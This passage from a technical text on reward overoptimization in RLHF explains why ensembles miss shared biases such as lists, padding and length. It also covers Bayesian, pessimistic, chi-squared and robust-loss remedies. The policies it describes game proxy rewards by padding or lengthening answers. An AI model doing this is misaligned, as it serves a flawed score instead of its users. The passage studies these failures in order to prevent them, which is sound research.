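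Some failures persisted with every kind of ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, compared with about half of the optimized policy's answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble scored the change higher, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the failure. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers and still extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the data.

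Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for averages. As an ensemble grows, the gold reward of its tilted policy approaches that of a policy tilted towards the average of all reward models the training process could produce. The resulting policy is optimal if that average equals the gold reward, but if every model overrates padding, the policy converges on the version that pads. The error from using a finite ensemble of n models shrinks as 1/√n, but its worst-case constant grows exponentially with λ. With rewards between −2 and 2 and λ = 4, the constant can be as large as 36 million, so the theorem guarantees little under strong optimization.

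### Bayesian reward models

A posterior over reward functions can measure uncertainty without a group of separately trained models. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, which is narrower in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit more sharply. If the final layer is linear, the reward for an answer with features x has variance xᵀΣx, where Σ is the covariance of that layer's weights. This variance is large for combinations of features that were rare in the comparisons. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the reward in their Bayesian reward model to discourage answers far from the data.

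This can catch a shared extrapolation error that an ensemble misses, provided the features show that the text is unusual. It can then raise the peak, because the optimizer moves towards well-supported answers. But the variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate, even if they all share the same bias.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Another approach, from Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty should be small for typical samples from the model and large for atypical ones. The method succeeds if the reduced score is never above the gold reward and is close to it for good answers. It can catch strange text that exploits the reward model, but not a bias towards a common style, and it may reject an excellent answer because it is unusual.

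Huang and colleagues (2024 and 2025) instead make the policy pessimistic through the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)² / π0(y) − 1,

a close relative of the Rényi divergence that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The reason for choosing it is an inequality. If the proxy's root-mean-square error under π0 is ε, then the mean proxy reward and mean gold reward under any policy π differ by at most

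ε · √(1 + χ²(π‖π0)).

No similar bound holds for the KL divergence, as the examples with heavy tails showed.

Maximizing the mean proxy reward minus c/2 times χ² gives a policy proportional to π0(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − ν), where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Relative to π0, an answer's probability therefore grows linearly with its reward above ν, rather than exponentially as it does under the KL penalty. In the three-answer example, the best coefficient is c = 0.31. The policy then gives the thorough answer 94% of the time, the padded one 6%, and the plain one never. Its mean gold reward is 0.81, compared with 0.42 for the best KL penalty.

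The higher peak depends on the worst answer being rare, as it did with the extra weight on the reference policy in the previous section. With a very small penalty, the policy still ends up padding every answer. The penalty also doesn't depend on how uncertain a score is, so it treats a rare answer with a reliable score exactly like a rare answer with a doubtful one.

### Changing how the reward model learns

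All the remedies so far leave the reward model's training unchanged and adjust what comes afterwards. Statisticians can also replace the log-likelihood with a robust loss, which limits the influence of observations that fit the model badly. Jewson reviews several, including losses based on the density power divergence. For a choice between two answers, one of these is equivalent to the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Unlike the negative log-likelihood, this loss can't exceed 1.

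An invented example shows the possible benefit. A reward model has a single weight w, and the reward gap between two answers is w times their difference in one feature. In 99% of comparisons the difference is 1 and people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for w = 1. In the remaining 1% the difference is 20 and the labels are always wrong. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives w = 0.15, while squared error gives 1.00.

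However, if the reward model is flexible enough to match every choice probability, both losses give the same answer. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of people choose to leave the information out, and the model learns that proportion with either loss. A robust loss therefore can't fix hidden disagreement or a bias that all labellers share. When the model is correct, a robust loss also uses the data somewhat less efficiently than the log-likelihood does. If the developer wants a posterior rather than a single best fit, the loss needs a suitable scale, which brings back the problem of choosing a power.

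Jewson's review doesn't cover reward models, but the earlier example of two imperfect models is a reason for caution. The model that was badly wrong about rare padded answers had a 21% lower KL divergence from the true choices than the other model. Under squared error its advantage grows to 36%, because squared error gives even less weight to a few very bad predictions. Those predictions are about the answers that a strong optimizer would produce.
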